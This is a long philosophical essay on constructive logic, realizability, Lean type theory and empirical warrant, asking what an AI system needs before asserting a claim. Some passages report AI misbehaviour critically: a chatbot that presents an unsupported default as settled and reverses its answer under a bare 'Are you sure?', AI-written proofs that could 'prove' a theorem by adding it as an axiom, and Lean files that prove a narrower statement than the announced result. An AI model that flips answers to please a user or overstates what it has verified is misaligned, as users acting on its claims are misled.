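In reliabilism, an epistemological theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, whether a belief is justified also depends on the process behind it. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works or that it is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses "computational reliabilism", a version for computers that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. In this version, a person who believes the result of a reliable computational process is justified in believing it.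 The theory is meant for epistemically opaque systems, whose users do not know all the steps relevant to trusting the result.

Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* argues that revealing an algorithm's inner logic doesn't justify its outputs, so transparency is the wrong thing to ask for. Durán and Formanek instead list four kinds of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

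Reliabilists and users of realizability both judge an answer by the procedure that produced it, whether or not anyone can see that the procedure is good. They differ over error. A system that is right about 99 percent of the programs it meets may be a reliable source on halting, but it isn't a realizer, because a realizer must never fail. A system that often fails to factor large numbers may be an unreliable source, but it produces a witness each time it outputs two factors. Reliabilists also face a version of the single-case problem. A program that always prints "yes" has a perfect record on any single question whose answer is yes, so reliabilists have to specify which family of questions they measure reliability over.

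Schmidt and Blatt raise two objections. The first is that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, not to the software alone. Their example is a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs, whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while one who knows the limits of the recognition software will be more careful. The same output is then part of a reliable process for one operator and an unreliable process for the other. The second objection is that how often the process must produce true beliefs depends on the moral stakes. To act responsibly, people need reasons to trust the system, and most users will have to get those reasons from institutions that certify it.

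This brings reliabilism somewhat closer to the constructive rule, since users now need grounds they can state. But those grounds concern the system's general performance, whereas a constructive speaker needs grounds for the particular claim. A dependable but opaque AI system could satisfy Kleene's definition if it correctly answered every question in some family and supplied any witness required. Its users could not establish this from its record, because the system could fail on the next question after any finite run of right answers. Of the four kinds of evidence, only verification could establish it, and only if the verification were a mathematical proof that the program is correct.

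A system can qualify even if its users can't understand how it works. People who multiply two long numbers on a calculator can't follow its circuits, but they are entitled to assert the answer because mathematicians have proved the method correct. I think the same should hold for an AI system with a correctness proof. Without one, the system may be a realizer, but nobody is yet entitled to assert its answers on that basis alone.

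### Classical proofs as programs

For a long time, most logicians believed that only constructive proofs correspond to programs. In 1990 Timothy Griffin's *A Formulae-as-Types Notion of Control* showed that classical proofs do too, if programs are allowed to jump. At any point in a computation, the part that remains to be done with the current result is called the continuation. The programming language Scheme has an operator that lets a program store its continuation and return to it later, abandoning whatever it was doing in the meantime. Griffin found that a similar operator corresponds exactly to double negation elimination. Given a program for "not not p", the operator yields a program for p.

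The type of a classical program guarantees less than the type of a constructive one. A constructive program for "if p then q" takes evidence for p and returns evidence for q. A classical program for the same statement may jump elsewhere and never return to its caller, and Griffin notes that one cannot tell from its type whether it will return.

Wadler (2003), in *Call-by-Value is Dual to Call-by-Name*, describes the program for "p or not p". It first returns the right-hand side, "not p", as a procedure that accepts evidence for p. If no evidence ever arrives, nothing more happens. If some does, the program jumps back to where it gave its first answer and instead returns the left-hand side, "p", with that evidence.

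Wadler illustrates this with a story adapted from Peter Selinger. The devil offers a man either (a) a billion dollars or (b) any wish, in return for a billion dollars. The devil will choose which. The man accepts, and the devil chooses (b). After many years, the man collects the money and hands it over in a suitcase. The devil then says he meant (a) and gives the man back the same suitcase.

The devil keeps his word, but the man gains nothing. The devil's offer uses the same construction that proved "not not (p or not p)", except that the rest of the computation replaces the supposed refuting machine. Running the classical program therefore gives a listener no more information about p than the double negation did.

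### Claims that an opponent can correct

Retractable claims can still lead to useful results. Coquand's *A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic* (1993) treats a statement as a game between Eloise, who defends it, and Abelard, who attacks it. When Eloise cannot take back moves, she has a winning strategy if and only if the statement is intuitionistically true. For classical truth, Coquand lets her return to earlier positions and choose a different move, while Abelard must always answer her latest move.

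Suppose Eloise defends the claim that a function *f* on the whole numbers takes a minimum value. No program can compute where the minimum is for every *f*, so she starts by guessing that it is at 0. If Abelard finds a number at which *f* is smaller, she adopts that number as her new guess. Each correction lowers the value of *f* at her guess, and a sequence of whole numbers cannot fall forever, so she wins after finitely many corrections.

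Eloise may win without having found where *f* is smallest. In *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, Coquand (2026) plays her strategy against an opponent who needs a number *u* such that *f*(*u*) is no greater than *f*(*u* + 1). Suppose the first four values of *f* are 10, 8, 3 and 27. Eloise proposes that *f* is smallest at 0, and the opponent objects that *f*(1) is smaller. She proposes 1, and the opponent objects that *f*(2) is smaller. She proposes 2, and the opponent stops with *u* = 2, because 3 is less than 27. If *f*(4) is 0, all three of her proposals were false, but *u* = 2 is still correct and anyone can check it.

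*Interactive Learning-Based Realizability for Heyting Arithmetic with EM1* (Aschieri and Berardi, 2010) builds a version of realizability on this idea. It covers excluded middle for statements that some number has a mechanically checkable property. The program is a learner that keeps a finite list of facts it has checked. If the list contains no example, it assumes none exists. If this leads to a false prediction, the learner adds the counterexample to the list and changes its answer. It changes its answer to any one question at most once, because a checked example remains an example. A computation that ends can consult excluded middle only finitely many times, so a finite list is enough to find a correct witness. Aschieri and Berardi compare these assumptions to scientific hypotheses in Karl Popper's sense, which experiments can refute but never verify.

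### Chatbots that reverse their answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any input makes a program crash, and the chatbot answers that none does. The user then supplies an input, the program crashes when the chatbot runs it on that input, and the chatbot reverses its answer. This matches the classical program for "p or not p". The reversal is sound because the chatbot now has a witness, although the user had to find it.

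The chatbot's first answer was only a default. Presenting it as settled was misleading, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The chatbot could have reported that it had found none so far and explained how it had searched. This matters to a user who acts on the answer before a counterexample turns up.

If the user only writes "Are you sure?" and the chatbot reverses, the classical reading does not excuse it, because the question is not evidence that some input causes a crash. The chatbot has replaced an unsupported negative claim with an existence claim that has no witness. If it switches back after another challenge, it behaves unlike Aschieri and Berardi's learner, which never gives up a checked example. The challenge may prompt the chatbot to test the program again and find a crash, in which case the new test justifies the reversal. A fabricated counterexample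 would not justify it, which is why the learner adds only facts that it has computed.

An answer that survives every challenge may also be false. Coquand reports an example due to Sergei Soloviev, in which Eloise defends the false claim that some value of a function *f* is at least as large as every number. The function is Ackermann's, which is computable but eventually outgrows every function in a large class, the primitive recursive functions. If Abelard must choose his replies by a primitive recursive method, Eloise can propose the value at 0, then at 1, then at 2, until he fails to reply with a larger number and she wins. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing resources can "lead the other player in believing a false statement". Likewise, a chatbot may have answered all of a user's objections only because the user could not find the right one.

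## What does type theory add, and do AI-written proofs meet the standard?

A program can be a correct realizer even if no one can tell that it is. Type theory solves this problem by requiring authors to write the evidence for a claim into the program itself, in a language whose rules a machine can check. The proof assistant Lean is based on type theory, and in 2026 AI systems wrote Lean proofs that run to millions of lines. These proofs come closer than most AI output to meeting the constructive rule, but the best documented of them relies on an axiom that implies excluded middle.

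### Propositions as types

In a typed programming language, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from whole numbers to whole numbers". The compiler rejects a program that gives a function input of the wrong type. The American logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard noticed that the BHK clauses describe such types. Each proposition corresponds to a type whose members are proofs of that proposition. The type for "p and q" contains pairs of a proof of p and a proof of q, and the type for "if p then q" contains functions from proofs of p to proofs of q.

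For example, the program that takes a pair (*a*, *b*) and returns (*b*, *a*) proves "if p and q, then q and p". The compiler checks the proof by confirming that (*b*, *a*) has the type "q and p" whenever *a* has type p and *b* has type q. It can do this without running the program, whatever p and q mean.

An expression of this kind contains much more information than one of Kleene's realizers. A program that always outputs 0 realizes Fermat's Last Theorem, but an expression whose type is Fermat's Last Theorem must contain a proof of it. Anthropic's Lean version of that proof has 13 million lines, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

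### What an asserter owes a hearer

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed a constructive type theory from the early 1970s. In his account, a speaker asserts a judgement, and the basic form of judgement is "*a* is a proof of A", written *a* : A. The more familiar judgement "A is true" is an abbreviation. A speaker who makes it has some proof *a* but leaves it out.

Martin-Löf pointed out in 1994 that *a* : A is much easier to check than "A is true". Checking *a* : A requires only *a* and A. A program works through *a* from its smallest parts outwards, computes the type of each part, and compares the result with A. In the standard version of Martin-Löf's theory, this always ends with a yes or a no. No program can do the same for "A is true" in general, because it would have to find a proof or rule one out. Type theory gains this test, which realizers lack, by requiring the author to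 do more work and supply the evidence in full.

In lectures in the 2010s, Martin-Löf described assertion as giving the hearer the right to ask for a proof and the speaker the duty to produce one when asked. A speaker should therefore assert something only if they know how to prove it. Kolmogorov treated an assertion as a claim to have solved a problem, and Martin-Löf also required the speaker to be ready to show the solution to someone else.

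Instead of a finished proof, the speaker may have a method for producing one, and a type-theoretic expression can be such a method. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, notes that in the purely computational part of the system, every complete expression for a whole number evaluates to a numeral. So a hearer with the expression can do the computation without the speaker's help.

Philosophers who deny that language models make assertions would presumably also deny that the models have a duty to justify their claims when asked. But a system that attaches a proof to its claim has already supplied the justification, and the hearer only needs a program that checks proofs.

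### One existence claim as two types

In Martin-Löf's theory, "some *x* has the property" is a type of pairs, each made up of a value and evidence that the value has the property. Lean has this type too, but its "there exists" is a different one. The claim that some prime lies between 95 and 105 shows the difference. It is true three times over, because 97, 101 and 103 are all prime. In Lean, the two versions look like this:

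```
{ n : ℕ // 95 < n ∧ n < 105 ∧ n.Prime }
∃ n : ℕ, 95 < n ∧ n < 105 ∧ n.Prime
```

The first line is the type of pairs. One member pairs 97 with a proof that 97 meets the conditions, and another pairs 101 with a proof that 101 does. A program that receives either member can return its number.

The second line is the proposition that such a number exists. The two authors can prove it with the same ingredients, but in Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Suppose a function could take a proof of the second line and return the number its author had used. It would return 97 for one proof and 101 for the other. But the proofs are equal, and a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so 97 would equal 101. Lean therefore provides no general way to compute the witness from a proof that something exists.

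Anyone who opens the source file can still read the number 97 there, and other proofs can use it, but a program can't use it as data. For this claim, a program can search for a suitable number instead, because it can test whether any given number qualifies. It tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the existence proof guarantees that the search ends. It returns 97 even if the author's proof used 101. This method doesn't work for properties that no program can test.

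Lean also has an axiom, `Classical.choice`, that produces a member of a type from a proof that the type has one. In the example, it gives a number that Lean can prove is prime and between 95 and 105, but no computation shows which of the three primes in that range it is. The textbook describes the axiom as producing data "magically". Lean requires any definition of data that uses the axiom to be labeled "noncomputable".

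The type of pairs is proof-relevant, meaning that it records which witness a claim has, but Lean's "there exists" is not. Lean's designers made "there exists" work this way so that people could reason classically about programs without affecting how the programs run. Lean deletes the proofs when it compiles a program.

### How Lean derives excluded middle

In Martin-Löf's theory, the axiom of choice can be proved constructively. A proof that every *x* has a suitable *y* is a function that returns, for each *x*, a pair containing such a *y* and a proof that it is suitable. Taking the first member of each pair gives a function that chooses a *y* for every *x*. Lean's existence proofs do not provide *y* as data, so its library adds choice as an axiom, which in Lean implies excluded middle.

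The argument is known as Diaconescu's theorem. It also needs two other axioms, `propext` and `Quot.sound`, which together ensure that two sets with the same members are equal. Lean's version uses truth values, but the argument is easier to follow with the numbers 0 and 1.

1. Take any proposition p. Let U be the set of those *n* among 0 and 1 for which "*n* = 1 or p" holds, and let V be the set of those for which "*n* = 0 or p" holds.
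2. U has a member, because 1 belongs to it whatever p is. V has a member too, because 0 belongs to it. Let the choice axiom pick *u* from U and *v* from V.
3. By the definitions of the sets, "*u* = 1 or p" and "*v* = 0 or p" both hold. So either p holds, or *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.
4. Suppose that *u* is 1 and *v* is 0. If p held as well, U and V would both contain 0 and 1, so they would be the same set. The axiom would then pick the same number from both, but *u* and *v* are different. So "not p" holds.
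5. Therefore "p or not p" holds.

We can't use this proof to find out whether p is true, because `Classical.choice` does not compute *u* and *v*. If it did, we could settle any mathematical question, including whether the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in pi, by comparing two numbers.

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For excluded middle, it lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which Lean users call the three standard axioms. If a theorem's list includes neither `Classical.choice` nor any nonstandard axiom, the proof has not used excluded middle.

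The presence of `Classical.choice` is less informative. Lean's reference manual gives the example of a function that returns *k* if *k* is odd and *k* + 1 otherwise, with a proof that the result is correct. The proof considers the odd and even cases separately. The usual command for doing this uses the general law of excluded middle, even though oddness can be checked directly, so all three axioms appear in the axiom list. The function still runs because the axioms occur only in the proof.

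Proof irrelevance also makes it impossible to state inside Lean that a theorem has a constructive proof. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that no proposition can mean "p has a proof that avoids choice", because Lean treats all proofs of p as equal. Only a tool that inspects the proof from outside the logic, such as `#print axioms`, can distinguish proofs that use choice from those that don't.

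### Which axioms AI-written proofs use

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked at once to find the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They found it 88 hours after the first agents started, and another AI model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove breakdown with no outside force, again with a Lean version (Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

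OpenAI's Lean files build on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which uses the axiom of choice throughout. A proof about smooth functions that relies on Mathlib can hardly avoid that axiom. The introduction to the files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, does not list axioms, but it directs readers who want an independent check to a tool named *Comparator*. The tool tests whether a Lean file proves a given statement using only permitted axioms, and its example configuration permits only the three standard ones. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, another project about the same equations, proves that solutions exist in a generalized sense, and its four main theorems depend on exactly those three axioms.

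Lists of the axioms used in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, are public. Anthropic's model Claude helped find the proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result in a separate check on other computers.

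### Two separate demands

Requiring an asserter to hold a checkable proof does not imply a ban on excluded middle. The Riemann proof, for example, is checkable and uses excluded middle. Avoiding excluded middle also doesn't guarantee a checkable proof, since Brouwer avoided it but offered only mental constructions, which can't be checked.

Mathematicians have adopted the first demand for AI-written proofs but not the second. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria for accepting the proof: the formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. None concerns choice or excluded middle. In a discussion that Hatfield (2026) started, Johan Commelin called Comparator "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs", and Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems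 also uses it. Users check axiom lists mainly to catch gaps and extra assumptions, since an AI system could otherwise "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

The two policies give the same result for a plain yes-or-no question. A system that follows the mathematicians' rule may assert that the digit 7 either occurs infinitely often in pi or does not, because Lean accepts a one-line proof of this from excluded middle. But if a user asks which is true, the system has to abstain, just as a constructive speaker would.

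The policies differ when the claim itself contains an "or" or a "some", and how much this matters depends on the theorem. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of each whole number, which a computer can check for any one number. A claim of this form has no witness, so a classical proof of it leaves out no number or other object. The Navier–Stokes theorem claims that there exist an initial state and a force that together make smooth motion break down. The theorem in OpenAI's paper starts from a fluid at rest, so the initial state is explicit and a constructive listener would ask only for the force. An axiom list that includes `Classical.choice` does not settle whether the proof provides a way to compute the force, so someone would have to examine the construction.

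The size of these proofs raises a different question about the constructive rule, because nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Dozens of people have compiled the code, and several independently written checkers have accepted the exported proof. Using several checkers matters because, as the Xena Project notes, Lean itself has had a bug that made it unsound. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, there is also a proof, assuming set theory, that two of the checkers accept only valid proofs. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, so these results are a good answer to a hearer who asks Martin-Löf's question.

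The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not have satisfied Brouwer, because no person has thought it all the way through. Rubinstein has begun writing a version for human readers. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. For now, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without fully understanding why. A standard for AI output can accept such a proof, because the standard's purpose is to establish what users may rely on.

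### Checked proofs of a different statement

A proof checker can confirm that *a* is a proof of A, but not that A expresses the result that was announced. In an example from the Xena Project, a Lean file defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The definition compiles, but the claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to prove the claim would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof.

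In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its AI had produced, some of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

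Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. By contrast, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The Lean community put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

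The Navier–Stokes problem shows that even a correct formal statement can be narrower than a headline. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B say that motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, and C and D say that it can break down for some initial state and some force. OpenAI proved C and D, which do not contradict A and B because they allow a force. After September, "the equations can blow up" had been proved for a fluid under a suitable force but was still open for a fluid with no outside force. The November proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster settled the unforced case.

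A written proof may also differ from the Lean proof published with it. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in its paper. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which Hansen shows is harder in general than the halting problem. No single method can therefore work for every text, but a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its Lean version.

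If a theorem's written and Lean statements match and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is established, but the written proof may still contain errors. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) makes this explicit for a procedure in which a language model writes a proof and translates it into Lean, and a person then checks that the premises and conclusion match in both versions. So even if Hansen is right about the mismatch, the Lean proof still establishes OpenAI's theorem. But someone who has read only the written proof cannot treat the Lean check as evidence that each step they read is correct.

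### Right verdicts without valid proofs

Most AI output has no proof attached, and a system that usually gives right answers may still be unable to supply one. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five language models on 200 pairs of programs in two small programming languages. The first task was to decide, in free-form answers, whether the two programs in each pair behave the same. A separate task was to write a proof in a format that software could check. Each proof matches up parts of the two programs and states how their variables are related before and after each part runs. The table shows the results of the models' first attempts, before any feedback.

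| Model | Right verdicts (of 200) | Accepted proofs (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 200 | 188 |
| Opus-5.5 | 182 | 109 |
| GLM-5.3 | 173 | 106 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 157 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 194 | 80 |
| All five | 906 of 1,000 | 564 of 1,000 |

Qwen3.8-27B ranked second on verdicts and last on proofs. In 377 cases, a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof. The verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 200 pairs were equivalent, so a program that always printed "equivalent" would have scored 1,000 out of 1,000.

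In one example, two programs draw a row of a fractal image pixel by pixel. The original sets the variables *x* and *y* back to zero at the end of each pixel, while the faster version does this at the start of the next one. Opus-5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that *x* and *y* agree in both programs whenever the main loop repeats. In a test run, the original had (0, 0) at the start of the second iteration and the faster version had (5, 0). When Opus-5.5 had to write a checkable proof, its first attempt assumed most of the argument. After two rounds of refinement, it produced a complete proof, which treats the period between the two resets as a separate case.

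Of the 436 rejected proofs, 170 failed because the checker could not read their format, and the models repaired 126 of these after feedback. With feedback, accepted proofs rose from 564 to 797 overall and from 109 to 195 for Opus-5.5. The gap between verdicts and proofs on the first attempt therefore partly reflects the models' unfamiliarity with the format.

However, an accepted proof may contain little reasoning by the model. The format allowed models to leave steps as assumptions, which an automatic solver then tested. GPT-6-Luna left everything to the solver in 38 of its 81 accepted first attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 50 of its 80. That matters for judging the models, but a user relying on the result has no reason to care whether the model or the solver did the work. The solver's checks hold only within set bounds, which matters more to the user because it makes an accepted proof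 weaker than a Lean proof that covers every input.

Models are also imperfect judges of their own proofs. When Wang and colleagues asked them about individual steps, they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models working in simple formal logic often wrote proofs containing invalid steps that they could recognise and reject in isolation. A system allowed to assert whatever it judged it could prove would therefore assert some false claims, so it has to submit its proofs to a separate checker. In the equivalence study, that requirement would have reduced the verdicts the models could present as settled from 1,000 to 564 without feedback, or to 797 with it.

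## Can claims about the physical and social world have witnesses?

Proof checkers such as Lean work only on formal statements, so they cannot confirm that it rained last night or that a sample contains lead. Much of what people ask AI systems is about facts of this kind. The evidence for them comes from observation, instruments, documents and other people, and it seldom rules out error completely. To apply the constructive rule to such facts, we need to replace proof with what philosophers call warrant, meaning evidence good enough to justify an assertion.

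### Dummett's programme

In the 1960s and 1970s, Michael Dummett proposed that to know what a sentence means is to know when one would be justified in asserting it, rather than, as on the more usual view, to know what would make it true. Intuitionists already explained mathematical sentences this way, with proof as the justification. Dummett wanted to extend the idea to the rest of language and so make progress on disputes about realism, the view that statements can be true even if nobody could ever find out. For example, if the conditions that justify assertions were enough to explain how people talk about the past, that talk would not commit them to truths that nobody could discover.

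In *Meaning and Assertibility* (2012), Crispin Wright judges that Dummett's side lost the debate, though he had once been among its strongest sympathisers. One problem is that sentences with different meanings can have the same warrant. The evidence that justifies "I will live to ninety" also justifies "I foresee that I will live to ninety". But their negations differ, since someone may live to ninety without ever foreseeing it. Another problem is that a single sentence can have many unrelated warrants. Someone may be justified in saying it rained last night because they heard the rain, saw wet streets in the morning or remember being out in it. Each of these counts as evidence only against a background of other beliefs. The BHK clauses define the proofs of a complex sentence in terms of proofs of its parts, and Wright thinks nobody has any idea how to do the same for warrants of this kind.

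These objections are more serious for a theory of meaning than for a rule about assertion, because the rule can take the meanings of sentences for granted. Wright also points out that an assertion is an action, so evidence can justify it only relative to a goal, and a lie may serve a speaker's goals. "Justified assertion" therefore presupposes the aim of telling the truth, which is awkward for a philosopher who hopes to explain meaning without the notion of truth. Developers who set a standard for AI output can stipulate that aim, but they still face the problem of variety, because they have to decide which kinds of evidence are enough for which claims.

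### Warrant that survives all further inquiry

A claim can be warranted but false. In *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, Hoffmann notes that people in 1050 might have been justified in asserting that the earth is flat. Wright responded to such cases with the notion of superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if somebody has, or could get, a warrant for it that would survive any amount of scrutiny and any improvement in their information. "The earth is flat" fails this test because later information defeated whatever warrant people had.

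Wright argued that superassertibility could serve as truth in at least some areas of discourse. His *Realism, Pure and Simple* (1994), a reply to Timothy Williamson, reports Williamson's objection that it could do so only in very limited areas. *Superassertibility and the Equivalence Schema* (2007) argues that Wright failed to prove that superassertibility satisfies the principle that it is true that P if and only if P. Hoffmann offers possible counterexamples. For example, a black hole may contain a certain amount of some kind of matter, but no information can leave it, so no inquiry would ever warrant a statement of the amount.

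Superassertibility has a more practical drawback as a standard for deciding what to assert. Nobody can survey all future information, so a speaker may be unable to tell whether their warrant will last.

### "Or": what Hardy heard

In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett discusses what he calls the fundamental assumption, that anyone entitled to assert "A or B" could have gained that entitlement by establishing A or by establishing B. This is the counterpart for warrants of the BHK clause for "or".

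Everyday speech seems to be full of exceptions to the principle. A reliable friend may tell us that one of two things happened without telling us which. Dummett replies that the principle applies to the knowledge of a whole community, and whoever first established the fact may have known which it was. He treats memory in the same way. An eyewitness may remember that Gertrude or Diana tore up her invitation but forget which one, though the eyewitness knew at the time.

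These replies don't help with Dummett's next example. Suppose that Thomas Hardy, Admiral Nelson's captain at Trafalgar, heard the dying Nelson say either "Kismet, Hardy" or "Kiss me, Hardy", but could not make out which. No earlier informant knew the answer, and Hardy has not forgotten it, since what he perceived was only that Nelson said one or the other.

Dummett covers such cases with the words "could have". If I see a child run out of a house, I may say that a boy or a girl ran out, because I could have found out which. Similarly, someone closer to Nelson might have heard the words clearly. Dummett argues that ordinary deduction already needs this idea. Euler proved that no route crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. If observers saw a traveller cross all seven, we can conclude that he crossed some bridge at least twice, even if nobody noticed. The conclusion is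 justified because observers at the bridges could have counted his crossings.

How much the principle excludes then depends on how broadly we read "could have". A realist may apply it to an ideal observer with unlimited powers. For a realist, one side of "p or not p" is always true, so such an observer could always recognise it, and the principle excludes almost nothing. Dummett's stricter reading requires a procedure that was actually available at the time. On that reading, whether Hardy may report what he heard depends on whether anybody on deck could have heard better, which seems irrelevant to the quality of his own evidence.

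A usable standard has to let Hardy make his report, though it can still forbid him to assert either side alone. His evidence supports the "or" statement as a whole, since it rules out "Farewell, Hardy" and everything else that sounds different. Allowing the report departs from the BHK clause for "or", but it does not bring back the law of excluded middle, which would let him assert "p or not p" with no evidence.

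### "Some": a theft without a suspect

Claims about unknown people and causes raise the same difficulty. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, describe a passenger whose wallet disappears on the subway. The backpack pocket that held it has been cut, so the passenger knows that somebody stole it. The BHK clause for "some" requires a particular person and a proof that this person did it. The passenger can supply neither, having no idea who the thief was.

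We have to separate the instance from the evidence to say whether this claim has a witness. The instance is the thief, whom nobody can name, and the evidence is the cut backpack, which anyone can inspect. An AI system that reads a server log and reports that somebody entered an account without permission is in the same position as the passenger. It can attach the log as evidence, but it has no grounds for naming the intruder if the log does not identify them.

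### "Not": missing evidence and refutation

De and Omori's *More on Empirical Negation* shows why the constructive "not", which requires a contradiction such as 0 = 1, does not work for ordinary facts. Suppose a garden does not have ten thousand leaves, but somebody spends a day counting them, makes mistakes, and arrives at ten thousand. The count is evidence for the false claim that there are ten thousand leaves, but it cannot be turned into a proof that 0 = 1 or into evidence for any other obvious absurdity, so the constructive "not" does not apply to the claim.

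The constructive "not" is also too strong for admitting ignorance. It would make "nobody has decided p" mean that a decision on p would lead to a contradiction, and so that p is undecidable. The label "Undetermined" therefore had to stay outside the logic.

Michael De proposed adding a separate negation, called empirical negation and written ~, to express ignorance within the logic. "~A" means that there is not sufficient evidence at present that A. In Kripke's models, we mark one state as the present, and "~A" holds at every state if A does not hold at the marked one. Suppose the root of the earlier fork is the present, so that p is open. The table compares the two negations.

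| Statement | Root (present) | Yes-branch | No-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | yes | no |
| not p | no | no | yes |
| ~p | yes | yes | yes |

Both p and "~p" hold on the yes-branch, because "~p" still describes the evidence at the root. "~p" is like a dated entry in a laboratory notebook, which remains correct after a later experiment settles the question.

De and Omori take "A or ~A" as an axiom, since the present evidence for A is either sufficient or not. This does not restore the law of excluded middle, because "~A" does not imply "not A". Williamson had objected that an operator counts as negation only if "A and ~A" is contradictory in the ordinary constructive sense, which would make "~A" imply "not A". De and Omori reply that nobody can now have a warrant for both A and "~A", but someone in the future may have a warrant for A and a record that people once lacked one.

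An AI system that searches for evidence and finds none may therefore assert "~A", with a date and a description of the search. It needs more than that to assert that A is false. Missing evidence can sometimes support that conclusion. For example, a name's absence from a ship's passenger list supports the claim that the person was not on board, but only if there is reason to think the list is complete.

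David Nelson, who proved that theorems of constructive arithmetic have realizers, also developed a negation that requires direct evidence of falsehood. *Bilateralism with incompatible proofs and refutations* (Barroso-Nascimento, Osório and Pimentel, 2025) presents a recent version, in which proofs and refutations are separate kinds of evidence and a statement cannot have both without contradiction. For the garden, a refutation might be a careful count that comes to nine thousand. Direct refutation suits measurements, since an instrument can often show that a claim is false as directly as it can show that one is true. But a careful count can also be wrong, so two good measurements of the same garden may disagree, and the system cannot accept one as a proof and the other as a refutation without contradiction.

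### "Every": why no finite record is enough

Nelson's negation also changes what it takes to refute a claim about "every" case. In ordinary constructive logic, we can refute such a claim by deriving a contradiction from it, without finding the case that fails. Barroso-Nascimento and colleagues give the example of two statements, that an odd perfect number exists and that none does. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The statements contradict each other, so in ordinary constructive logic we can immediately refute the claim that both hold. To refute it with Nelson's negation, we must also identify which statement is false.

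Empirical generalisations usually fail in Nelson's way, when somebody finds a counterexample. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". Establishing the claim is much harder, because the BHK clause requires a method that yields, for any swan, a proof that it is white. We can establish a claim about all the books on a shelf by inspecting each one, but a list of white swans, however long, doesn't prove anything about a swan that is not on it. Artemov and Protopopescu note that before Europeans reached Australia, all their evidence supported the claim that all swans are white.

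A scientific theory could supply a general method, for instance by deriving the colour of any swan from its genes. But the theory itself includes general claims that rest on a finite number of observations. A strict constructive rule would therefore forbid anyone to assert a law of nature, though it would still let a speaker report that every swan observed so far was white. A rule that allows assertions of laws must accept justification that a later observation may defeat.

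### When new evidence cancels a warrant

An empirical warrant can be good when someone relies on it and stop being good later. Mathematicians withdraw a purported proof only because it contained a mistake and so was never a proof. This difference matters for the logic because Kripke's models assume that whatever holds at one state also holds at all later ones.

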